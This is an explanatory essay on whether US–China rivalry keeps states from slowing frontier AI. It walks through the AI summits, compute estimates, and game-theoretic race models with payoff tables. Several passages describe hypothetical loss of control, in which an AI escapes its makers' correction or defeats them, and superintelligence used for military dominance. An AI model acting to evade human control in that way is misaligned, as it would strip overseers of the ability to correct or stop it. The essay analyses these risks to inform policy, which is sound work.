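# Whether national-security competition stops states from slowing AI, and what the international AI summits show

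## What it would mean for a state to slow AI, and why rivalry might prevent it

Slowing artificial intelligence means developing more capable AI at a lower speed than would otherwise be possible. Some researchers, company heads and legislators want governments to do this because they fear that AI is advancing faster than the means of controlling it. A common reply is that no state will slow down while a rival continues, and for the United States that rival is China. This reply combines two claims, that states have not slowed AI and that rivalry is the reason. Even if states have not slowed AI, the reason could be something other than rivalry.

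Governments have discussed the dangers of AI at a series of summits, which began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and, in February 2026, New Delhi. The summits gave rival states a chance to agree on restraint. What happened at them is relevant to both claims, including the refusal of the United States and Britain to sign the 2025 Paris statement.

### Who builds frontier AI, and why governments want it

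Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Private companies build these models, and the largest of those companies are American. Building them takes a great deal of compute, or processing power, mainly from specialised chips in data centres. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading US developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in Nvidia H100 chip equivalents: about 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI separately estimates that five American firms (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at that date.

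China is the only country besides the United States near the frontier of AI. It has less compute but more companies. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, compares three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers. Private investors put $285.9 billion into AI in the United States in 2025 and $12.4 billion in China, according to Lynch (2026), in *Inside the AI Index*, though that comparison leaves out much of the money the Chinese state directs.

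The US and Chinese governments both treat AI as strategic, most plainly because of its use in cyber operations. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that one of the company's models, Claude Mythos Preview, found more than ten thousand serious software vulnerabilities in its first weeks of use by outside organisations. Defenders can patch such flaws, but attackers can also exploit them. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article on the race argument, collects officials' statements about AI's strategic importance, including its uses in spying and war. US Vice President JD Vance warned the Paris summit that authoritarian regimes were using AI, some of it stolen, for surveillance, intelligence and military purposes. China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council in 2023 that military AI might change how states fight. President Xi Jinping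 called AI "a strategic technology" in 2025, tied it to a new scientific and industrial revolution, and urged officials to master high-end chips at home.

A state can affect the speed of AI development in several ways. It can require a licence before a company trains or releases a model. It can cap the compute used in a training run, which is easier to enforce when a few firms own most of the chips. It can withhold funding, which would have more effect in China, where state guidance funds invested an estimated $912 billion in various industries, including AI, between 2000 and 2023. It can buy only from developers that meet its safety conditions, and it can use export rules to control which foreigners get its chips. Less obviously, it can use competition law, which companies might break by agreeing to slow down. Leicht and Singer (2026) point out in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*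 that a government would have to remove that legal obstacle for such an agreement to go ahead, and could instead use it to block the agreement.

### What counts as slowing

In a slowdown, which its advocates in the industry call pacing, AI development continues at a reduced speed. A pause, or moratorium, halts a defined kind of AI development for a set time or until some condition is met. Amodei (2026), the head of Anthropic, insists on the difference in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He defines pacing as companies continuing to train models but taking the time to make them safe, with outside evaluators confirming that they have done so.

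In a unilateral slowdown, a state or its companies slow down regardless of what rivals do. In a coordinated slowdown, rivals agree to slow together, each on condition that the others do. A voluntary commitment is a public promise with no legal penalty for breaking it. A unilateral slowdown can still be legally binding, if a state passes a law to slow alone, and rival companies can coordinate through voluntary promises. Anthropic offered something like such a promise in June 2026, when it wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. That week, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) covered a report in which OpenAI argued that no single company should decide the pace and that democratic governments must set the rules.

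Much of what governments and companies do about AI does not slow its development. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, regulate its use. They require providers to file their algorithms, undergo security assessments and keep content in line with "core socialist values", but they set no limit on how capable a model may become. The draft also contained a blanket licensing requirement, which would have slowed development more, but Beijing dropped it.

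A model can speed up the development of its successor even if the public can't use it. In April 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so that they could secure their software. Inside the company, the same model was speeding up research. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that their output was about four times what it would have been without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

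US export controls are the standard example of denying chips to a rival. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more AI computing power than its own factories could supply until 2028 or 2029. A ban on such sales slows China but does not limit American developers. A legal ceiling on the compute that American companies may use for training would be a slowdown in the sense used here, because the state would be restraining its own companies.

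### The argument from rivalry

Put as an argument, the claim that no state will do this has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Being ahead in AI matters greatly for national security.
2. The rival will not stop.
3. The leader's margin is too small to spend on caution.
4. No agreement to slow down could be checked.
5. So no state will slow its AI development, alone or with others.

The first three premises are meant to rule out slowing alone, and the fourth to rule out slowing together. Premise 2 is ambiguous. It may mean that the rival will not stop no matter what anyone else does, in which case an agreement is hopeless even with perfect inspection. Or it may mean only that the rival will not stop first, in which case a deal is possible in principle and the argument against slowing together depends on premise 4. People who say "China will never slow down" rarely make clear which they mean.

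The most ambitious argument for why being ahead in AI matters is what *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls the dominance doctrine. Its proponents expect that AI systems will at some point do most of the work of AI research. Each advance would then speed up the next, so a small lead would keep growing. The leader would be the first to reach superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human ability in almost every field, and would use it to develop weapons such as drone swarms, missile defences good enough to undo nuclear deterrence, and cyberattacks that disable an enemy's power to retaliate. The leader could then disarm its opponents with little harm to itself.

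Every step of this argument can fail. The dominance doctrine assumes that the winner keeps control of what it has built. Under what Amadori and colleagues call the extinction doctrine, the result is instead a loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests, and it hardly matters who built it first. Evidence that developers cannot reliably control their strongest models would therefore count against premise 1, as would evidence that an advantage in models does not become an advantage in power. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks why model capabilities should be decisive when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also win wars. Abiri adds that leads do not last, since the measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. That is good evidence about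 the recent past but weaker evidence against the dominance doctrine, whose proponents expect leads to become durable only once AI automates AI research. Premise 1 also does not need the whole doctrine, since a few months' advantage in finding software flaws may be enough to make a defence ministry care.

Evidence against premise 2 would be a rival that has restrained itself, has offered to, or is pursuing a different goal. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, China's foreign ministry spoke of "fearmongering". Singer attributes this response to the current geopolitical situation, which may change once Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. Chan (2026), in *Testimony of Kyle I. Chan*, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to practical use and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence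 (AI that can do most of what people can). If he is right, China may well keep developing AI without being in a race, a contest in which each side speeds up because it expects the other to and accepts more risk to stay ahead.

Premise 3 depends partly on a measurable quantity, the lead, which is the number of months the follower needs to reach what the leader can do today. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports an estimate of four months by Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, for Chinese models that anyone can download. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible gap at up to nine months. Amodei thinks that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability would greatly reduce the danger. If the follower kept its pace, a delay that long would erase the lead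 under either estimate, which is why so much of the debate is about agreements.

But the follower might not keep its pace if the leader slowed. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, divide Chinese capability into a homegrown part and a part that comes from the United States through smuggled chips, espionage and, above all, distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. To the extent that China advances by copying, an American slowdown would slow China too. Premise 3 would fail if the lead were longer than the delay safety work needs, or if the follower depended heavily on the leader.

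Premise 4 concerns verification, or how parties to an agreement check that the others are keeping it. Anthropic argues that this is difficult because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos and use general-purpose equipment, and because whoever cheats while others pause could take the lead. In the same document, Anthropic cites the treaty that banned intermediate-range nuclear missiles as proof that states can build inspection regimes, but warns that such regimes took decades. A working method of detecting large training runs in another country would be evidence against the premise. Outside observers can already learn a good deal. Epoch AI based its compute figures on power disclosures, financial filings and analysis of data centres. However, its range for Google DeepMind runs from 1 million to 2.5 million chips, and an inspector with that margin of error could not tell whether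 a developer had obeyed a cap or doubled it.

The argument also assumes, without saying so, that caution slows development. Abiri disputes this, arguing that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can help companies move faster. That may be true of much regulation, but not of a slowdown, which by definition makes development slower.

### Two readings, and some other explanations

On a strong reading of the conclusion, rivalry makes slowing impossible. One clear case of a state holding back its own frontier developers while its rival pressed on would refute this. On a weak reading, rivalry gives states more to lose by slowing, so they slow less, or later, or only when the danger looks greater. Isolated cases of restraint would not refute the weak reading, but evidence that governments behave much the same with or without a rival would.

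American politicians often talk as if the strong reading were true, but their positions fit the weak one better. In September 2026, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026), House Speaker Mike Johnson wanted "some guardrails" so long as the United States did not lose its edge over China. Facing the same competition from China, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader in the House, wanted to slow development.

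Even if no state has slowed AI, the cause may be something other than rivalry, such as profit. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes a few unencumbered companies racing for market share and investors' cash, and Amodei concedes that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom". Companies can also use national security to argue for what benefits them commercially. Abiri documents that in 2025 OpenAI told the US government that AI rules set by individual US states could undermine national security as well as competitiveness. OpenAI may have believed this, but the argument would have served its commercial interests even if it did not.

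Disbelief in the risk may also stop states from slowing AI. Asked in September 2026 about slowing down, President Donald Trump answered that "whoever wins with AI wins" and said that those raising the alarm were "bringing up things that won't happen". A day later he called the warnings a conspiracy, according to the headline of CNA's *Trump blasts 'sick conspiracy' against AI as warnings mount* (2026). A president who doesn't believe in the danger has no reason to slow down, even without competition from China.

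Dislike of regulation may also explain why states don't slow AI. When Trump took office in 2025, he rescinded the previous administration's order on AI, whose requirements the White House called "onerous", and Congress had for years failed to pass even narrow rules for the technology industry. Public demand for speed is an unlikely explanation, because between 55% and 77% of American adults in five national polls thought AI was moving too fast or should slow down (Hendrix 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*).

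These causes can operate together, and officials who have several reasons for a policy tend to give the most respectable one. But each cause has different implications. If rivalry is what holds Washington back, a credible Chinese offer to slow down should change American policy. If the cause is profit, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic would still be competing with each other after such an offer. If officials doubt that AI is dangerous, a bad enough accident should change their minds, whatever China does. And if a government simply dislikes regulation, it will resist even rules that wouldn't slow its developers.

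## When two states race although both fear the result

Suppose none of those other causes applied, so that company profits swayed neither government, and both believed frontier AI was dangerous and would rather go slowly. They may still race, because each has to guess what the other will do. Theorists can use game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, to work out exactly when this happens. Those who have applied it to AI disagree about the answer, mostly because they assume different things about how bad a catastrophe would be and how much better winning is than losing.

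### The security dilemma and two games

A security dilemma arises when the steps one state takes to be safer make its rival less safe, so the rival responds in kind, even if neither wants a fight. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that the prospect of superintelligence could set off an intense security dilemma, partly because governments can count each other's missiles but have only imprecise tests of AI capability. Washington and Beijing may therefore look at the same systems and disagree about who is ahead, and each may expect to win a war. The political scientist James Fearon, whom they cite, thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, but a government that is less sure of this may be quick to attack in a crisis, even if its fears are mistaken.

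In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). Its members may have meant this as self-protection, but Chinese officials would find it hard to tell such a programme from a bid for dominance.

Whether two states in this position can stop depends on how each ranks four outcomes: both hold back, both race, it races alone, or its rival races alone. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the American research organisation RAND, devised the best-known ranking in 1950. In their prisoner's dilemma, the police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they keep silent than if both betray each other. In the AI version, each state likes racing alone best, then mutual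 restraint, then a mutual race, and likes holding back alone least. Each state therefore does better by racing, whether or not its rival races.

A trust game has the same possible outcomes, but each state prefers mutual restraint to all the others. Each state holds back if it expects its rival to, and races if it expects its rival to race. Mutual restraint and a mutual race are therefore both Nash equilibria, meaning that neither state gains by changing course alone. Writers on AI also call this game a trust dilemma, a stag hunt or a coordination game.

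The premise that the rival will not stop could mean that it will keep racing whatever the other state does, as in a prisoner's dilemma, or only that it is unwilling to stop first, as may be the case in a trust game.

A model can produce a prisoner's dilemma by assuming that states care only about relative AI capability. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) defines a state's security as its own AI capability minus some multiple of its rival's. If safety work slows capability, a state that pauses while its rival continues loses security, so both cut safety to the minimum. The formula has no term for catastrophe, and whether real governments care only about relative capability is the point in dispute.

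### Trading safety for speed

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a randomly assigned level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and disaster is worth 0 to everyone. The value of a rival's success depends on the enmity between the teams, ranging from 1 at zero enmity (the same as winning) to 0 at full enmity (the same as a disaster).

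When every team knows every other's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its precautions depend on its lead. Suppose that enmity is at its maximum of 1 and the leader is ahead by 0.4. The runner-up can overtake it only by choosing a safety level more than 0.4 below the leader's. If the leader chose 0.6, the runner-up would choose just under 0.2 and win, because an almost 20% chance of success is better than losing, which gives it nothing. The leader is secure only if it cuts its safety level to 0.4. More generally, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, so a narrow lead is dangerous even though the leader still wins.

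The paper's formulas give the overall chance of disaster. The figures below are for a case in which capabilities vary over a range twice as wide as the boost a team gets from dropping all precautions.

| | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 19% | 23% |
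| Five teams, full enmity | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, the race is safer when there is less enmity between teams and, in most situations, when there are fewer teams. Surprisingly, knowledge of the teams' strengths makes it more dangerous. A team without that knowledge gains only a little, on average, by cutting its precautions, but a team that knows a rival is just behind can see that a small cut will decide the race. The race is always safest when no team knows even its own strength, although with low enmity it can be safer for all teams to know every team's strength than for each to know only its own.

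The model by Armstrong and colleagues does not show that governments should keep their progress secret. Each team in it chooses its precautions only once, so no team can respond to what another does. The model also assumes that a disaster is never worse than a hated rival's victory. If a disaster could be much worse than defeat, teams would have more reason to hold back.

### A race that neither side should want

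*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a race to superintelligence is a trust game. People who want the United States to race believe that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that states are well informed and care most about their own survival. The paper accepts these beliefs for the sake of argument and argues that they make racing a bad idea. A nuclear power about to lose its deterrent would have reason to attack its rival's data centres first. An AI able to defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its makers if they lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of it could overthrow their own country's democracy.

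Katzke and Futerman describe three ways the United States could race without provoking China to attack, and they find a problem with each. China might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to race either. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely because it would need so much energy and equipment. China might also hold off because it expected to win, but the race would then be so close that neither country could spare time for safety. Spying makes matters worse, because China could shrink the American lead by stealing results and would have more reason to use force if it couldn't steal them.

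To illustrate the trust game, they give each state a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. (Their printed table matches this description only if the first number in each cell is the column player's.) With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. This threshold is very low because they set the payoff for mutual restraint at 10, which is an illustration, not an estimate.

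In another of their examples, a less encouraging one, the United States is about to develop superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will go ahead, which it considers just as bad as losing control, because China would either lose control or gain a decisive military advantage. A state that cares about its own survival will go ahead. But if the 20% fell to 5% while the risk of losing control stayed at 10%, the same state would hold back.

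The argument that the AI race is a trust game has a weak point. In a trust game, a state must do worse by racing alone than it would if both states held back. But part of the danger comes from competition, which pushes both sides to neglect control of AI. A state whose rival had really stopped could take its time, and would face less of that danger than two states racing. The risks of an attack and of a seizure of power at home would remain, but they would have to be large to make racing alone worse than mutual restraint.

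### What changes when the race takes time

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), finds that two countries racing to build AGI may be in either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust game. In its model, each country chooses a normal or an accelerated pace. A country that accelerates alone is more likely to reach AGI first, but if either accelerates, both face extra danger. Suppose that accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50% to 80%, and that being first is worth 10 more than being second. Accelerating then gains the country 3, before subtracting the expected harm from the extra danger. If that harm is less than 3 for each country, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is more than 3, they are in a trust game.

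In this model, a country whose rival accelerates always does best to accelerate too, because the full danger arises as soon as one country speeds up, and a second adds none. If two racers are in fact more dangerous than one, as Abraham and colleagues accept they may be, a country has more reason to hold back than it does in the model.

In the repeated version of the game, the countries invest in rounds, and each round has some chance that AGI arrives and ends the game. Until then, both earn returns from weaker AI. Suppose a country must keep to one pace throughout and would gain 2 by accelerating alone, after subtracting its share of the danger. If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in any round, the country will accelerate unless the normal pace earns it 2 more per round than acceleration would. If the chance is only 10%, a difference of 0.22 is enough to prevent this. In a prisoner's dilemma,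 countries therefore have more reason to race if they believe AGI is near. If they believe it is far off, they have reason to hold back only if careful development also earns more in the meantime, which it won't if faster developers win the customers.

Repeated play also lets players punish a cheat. Players in a prisoner's dilemma can cooperate if they keep meeting, don't know which meeting will be the last, and care enough about the future. If they know which meeting is the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, so they have none in the meeting before it, and so on back to the first. AGI fits this model badly because a country that gets there by cheating has already won. But Abraham and colleagues show that the threat of a permanent race can keep both countries careful, as long as AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and two careful countries do better before it arrives than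 two racing ones.

Other assumptions reverse the effect of repeated play. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND publication, begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China sabotage each other. Repeating the game makes the rivalry worse, as does adding new "wonder weapons" or the option of striking first. Conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds dangers that threaten both countries and build up over time, such as misuse of AI or AI that does not pursue its makers' intended goals.

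Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model the pacing that Amodei called for in September 2026. Two firms adjust their speed continuously while safety research advances at a steady rate. There is no risk until a firm's AI gets ahead of the safety research. After that, a disaster that would end both firms' profits is possible, and it usually becomes more likely the further the leading firm gets ahead of the research. When the risk is low, the only stable outcome of the kind they study is a race. When it is high, pacing is stable but a permanent race is not. In between, both are stable, so two firms that would each earn more by pacing can still be stuck in a race. In one example from this middle range, slowing down is irrational for the leader because, if its rival keeps racing, it gets a payoff of 0.3396, slightly less than the 0.3448 it would get by never slowing.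 Faster safety research makes pacing easier, because a firm that waits for it gives up less growth.

Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy can undermine restraint. If firms can hide their progress for long enough, one that cheats can build a large lead before its rival reacts, and pacing then breaks down in much of the middle range. This finding nearly contradicts that of Armstrong and colleagues, but the two are compatible because they concern different uses of information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team makes one irrevocable choice and uses knowledge of its rival only to decide how much safety to give up. Fudenberg and Koh's firms can change speed at any time, so they can use the same knowledge to make their own restraint depend on their rival's. States that negotiate can also respond to each other, so the case for openness is more relevant to them, which is one reason verification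 matters.

### Four variables and four worlds

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a moratorium on superintelligence could be in a state's own interest. Two of its seven authors, Risto Uuk and Anthony Aguirre, are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a moratorium. Anyone can check the mathematics, but the affiliation is a good reason to look closely at the assumptions.

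In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause, and four variables determine which choice is rational:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the frontrunner is ahead of the laggard in things like compute, research and wealth.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0, where the loser of a safe race does as well as the winner, to 1, where the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence, C, falls on both states. A safe win is worth 1, so a C of 3 means that a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good.
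- Technological uncertainty, σ, is how far chance can upset the frontrunner's lead. When σ is close to zero, even a slight advantage decides the race.

A state that pauses is perfectly safe if it wins. A state that races has a safety level of 0.85, so if it wins there is a 15% chance of catastrophe. In return it gets a boost to its speed, B, equal to 0.15 divided by σ. Call q the probability that a state would lose if both states made the same choice. The appendix then gives two thresholds for each state. If its rival pauses, the state should also pause when

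C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − exp(−B)) × q − 1

If its rival races, the state should still pause when

C ≥ (0.85 × W ÷ 0.15) × (exp(B) − 1) × q − 1

Both thresholds rise with W and q. A state that would lose more by coming second, or is more likely to come second, must fear a catastrophe more before a pause makes sense.

The thresholds divide the possibilities into what Roussel and colleagues call four worlds. In Preemption, a race is the only stable outcome, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Trust is the trust game, in which the states will both pause or both race, depending on what they expect of each other. In Safe Harmony, the fear of catastrophe is so great that a mutual pause is the only stable outcome. For two equal rivals, the formulas give these boundaries:

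| Equal rivals | Preemption | Trust | Safe Harmony |
|---|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | C below 1.6 | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 5.9 | C above 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | C below 0.8 | C from 0.8 to 2.2 | C above 2.2 |

Restraint becomes easier when the winner's advantage shrinks, and also when luck plays a larger part, because racing then buys less.

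In Subversion, the fourth world, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. This happens only when one state is well ahead. Suppose that W is 1, σ is 0.1, C is 2, and the frontrunner would win 88% of the time if both made the same choice. The frontrunner should then pause even if the laggard races, because it would still win 62% of the time, and win safely. But racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 12% to 38%, which is worth the danger to it.

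The paper's formulas do not quite match its verbal description. In the formulas, when both states "pause", one of them still builds superintelligence safely and collects the prize. This is closer to a slowdown than to a moratorium, and it makes restraint more attractive because nobody would get the prize under a moratorium. The paper also presents σ as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible at all, yet in the formulas somebody always wins. A model in which superintelligence might never arrive could give different thresholds.

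### A worked example

The switch from one game to the other is easier to see in a simplified case where the two rivals are equal, a racer always beats a pauser, and the loser gets nothing. As before, racing carries a 15% chance of a catastrophe in which each side loses C.

If both states pause, each has an even chance of a safe win worth 1, so its expected payoff is 0.5. If only one races, it is certain to win the race, with an 85% chance of getting 1 and a 15% chance of losing C. The state that pauses gains nothing and still bears its share of any catastrophe. If both race, each has half of the 85% chance of a safe win and a 15% chance of losing C.

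| | C = 1 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 each | 0.5 each |
| One races | racer 0.70, pauser −0.15 | racer 0.40, pauser −0.45 |
| Both race | 0.275 each | −0.025 each |

When C is 1, each state does better by racing, whether the other pauses (0.70 rather than 0.5) or races (0.275 rather than −0.15). This is a prisoner's dilemma, because both states race and get 0.275 when they could have had 0.5 by both pausing. When C is 3, racing while the other pauses gets a state only 0.40, so each prefers to pause if the other pauses but still prefers to race if the other races. This is a trust game. The prisoner's dilemma becomes a trust game when C reaches about 2.33, or about 1.33 if the loser of a safe race keeps 0.3.

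Calling the AI race a trust game reveals little about whether states can escape it, because the confidence a state needs in its rival before pausing depends on the payoffs. At a C of 3, a state that pauses gains 0.10 if its rival pauses too, but loses 0.425 if its rival races. It should therefore pause only if it is more than 81% sure that its rival will. In Katzke and Futerman's illustration, also a trust game, the threshold is only 11%.

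The more a state fears catastrophe, the less sure it needs to be that its rival will pause before it pauses too. At a C of 10, it needs to be only 27% sure. But no amount of fear makes a state pause if it knows its rival is racing, because in this simplified case the risk is 15% whether one state races or both do. Pausing alone would give up the chance of winning without making anyone safer. In the full model, a state that pauses may still win, so a great enough fear can make it pause alone.

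*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a similar model but treats a mutual pause as a true halt, in which nobody builds superintelligence and nobody gains or loses anything. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, the race becomes a trust game when the probability of doom reaches 10%. In the worked example above, with the same values, this happens at 5%. In the essay's model, how much a state would hate to lose doesn't affect which game it is in, because nobody loses when nobody builds. It affects only how sure the state has to be that its rival will also stop. So an American official who thinks a Chinese victory would be terrible could still have good reason to want a mutual halt.

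### How far the models can be trusted

The 15% is a guess based on surveys. Roussel and colleagues note that median forecasts of human extinction are often around 5%, and that between 38% and 51% of more than 2,700 researchers saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. An earlier survey they cite gave a 31% chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes. They chose a figure in between. In the worked example, the switch to a trust game comes at a C of 2.33. It would come at 9 if the risk were 5%, and at about 0.6 if the risk were 31%. The surveys also don't measure the quantity the model uses, which is the risk from racing compared with the risk from going carefully. If a careful winner still had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the switch would come at 3.75.

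All the models of states treat each state as a single decision-maker. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments decide how fast their companies go, which is a bold assumption about the United States. Roussel and colleagues admit that a party facing an election every four years may make choices that are irrational for the country. A leader may also value the outcomes differently from the country as a whole. One commenter on the LessWrong essay noted that for an individual leader, superintelligence might mean living more or less forever instead of dying of old age. A leader who believed that would put a much higher value on winning soon.

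The race also has more than two players. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, going from two teams to five raised the chance of disaster from 42% to 67% when everyone knew everyone's strength. Trust is also harder to establish in a larger group. A state that is 90% sure its only rival will pause exceeds the 81% threshold in the worked example. If it had five rivals and was 90% sure of each separately, the chance that all five would pause would be only 59%. A two-player model may describe the United States and China fairly well, but the companies inside them poorly.

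Real people may not respond to risk as the models predict. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired 338 participants online and had each play a company developing a technology. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The player who got further won a prize, but a winner who had always chosen unsafe development then faced a risk of losing everything, set at 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In a simplified analysis of the game, starting safely and then copying the rival was the only stable strategy at 90% risk, while starting unsafely was stable at 60%. Yet players facing a 90% risk chose unsafe development about as often as those facing a 60% risk.

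The rival's behaviour mattered more. When two players were level and one had just chosen safe development, the odds of that player switching to unsafe development were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. Players who had fallen behind also tended to take more risks, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after the effects they set out to test did not appear, and they warn against reading them as cause and effect. The risk in the experiment also fell only on the player who took it, whereas a catastrophe would harm everyone. The Future of Life Institute helped fund this work too. An online game is weak evidence about governments, but it suggests that making leaders more aware of the danger may do less than showing them that the rival is holding back.

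### The danger that leaders believe in

Leaders act on the risk they perceive, which may be far from the real one. Amadori and colleagues distinguish three doctrines, each of which implies a different game. A leader who accepts the dominance doctrine will find it rational to race whatever the rival does, while one who accepts the extinction doctrine will see little value in winning. The replacement doctrine holds that AI will take over much human work without giving any state overwhelming military power or ending civilisation. A leader who believes this will see AI as an ordinary economic contest, with little reason for either panic or restraint.

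Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, so a moratorium may be closer to states' self-interest than people commonly assume. They cite the 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, which has more than 30,000 signatures, polls in which many Americans said they feared for humanity's future, President Biden's 2023 order on AI safety, and the safety institutes that governments then set up. Most of this is evidence of what experts and the public think, but their model depends on what decision-makers think, and the evidence about that is mixed. Trump rescinded Biden's order in 2025 and dismissed the warnings of September 2026. According to the LessWrong essay, President Xi has mentioned the risk of losing control of AI in a speech, but we can't tell from one speech how much weight he gives it.

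One unworried government is enough to start a race. Suppose that in the worked example one state believes C is 1, the other believes it is 3, and each knows what the other believes. The unworried state races because racing is better for it whatever the other does. The worried state knows this and races too, because pausing alone would be worse. An observer would see both states racing, although one would gladly have stopped if the other had. Further warnings about the danger would change this only if they convinced the unworried state, and the two would then be in a trust game.

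The models can therefore show when racing is rational, given certain consequences, odds and beliefs, but not which game the United States and China are playing. Two states race in a prisoner's dilemma, but mutual racing is also one of the two stable outcomes of a trust game, so the race itself does not reveal which game they are in. Each state's response to restraint by the other would be better evidence. If one credibly slowed down, its rival would slow down too in a trust game but take advantage in a prisoner's dilemma.

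The models also cannot settle whether rivalry is why states have not slowed. In Roussel and colleagues' model, rivalry has to be the reason, because the model contains no other motive for haste. A state with no rival would be certain to get 1 by going carefully, and rushing could only reduce that. Fudenberg and Koh include another motive: more capable AI earns more money in their model whatever the rival does. At low levels of risk, both firms make more by racing together than by pacing together. They would race even if each were certain the other would keep an agreement to slow down.

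## Whether the United States and China are in fact racing

Models of a race assume two rivals who want the same prize. The premise that the rival will not stop depends partly on whether the United States and China in fact want the same thing. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) recalls many conversations in which people around the AI industry admitted they knew little about China and then defended American strategy by appealing to what China would do.

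The United States and China might be racing for superintelligence, military strength, sales of chips and models abroad, or the use of AI throughout the economy. A race for superintelligence might have a single winner, but both countries can put AI to use in their factories, and slowing work on the most capable models would not set either back much in doing so.

### What Washington wants to win

President Trump's January 2025 order on AI called for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", as Abiri recounts. The administration published the plan that July as *Winning the Race*. Its first line states that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in AI". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* lists the plan's proposals: fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centres, pressure on US states not to regulate AI, and more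 government purchasing, especially by the Department of Defense.

American officials disagree about what winning would mean. Key officials under President Biden worried that AGI was near and that the first country to reach it would dominate permanently, so they restricted the chips China could buy. Several of Trump's officials rejected that view. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". David Sacks, then the White House's AI czar, defined victory as a world that "runs on the American technology stack, rather than China's", meaning American chips, models and software.

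These definitions lead to opposite policies on chips. If the goal is AGI, selling chips to China helps the rival, but if the goal is market share, every sale is progress. Rendall and colleagues cite the decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China, under certain conditions, as a sign that Washington has not consistently raced. The decision supports that conclusion about a race to superintelligence, but not about a race for market share.

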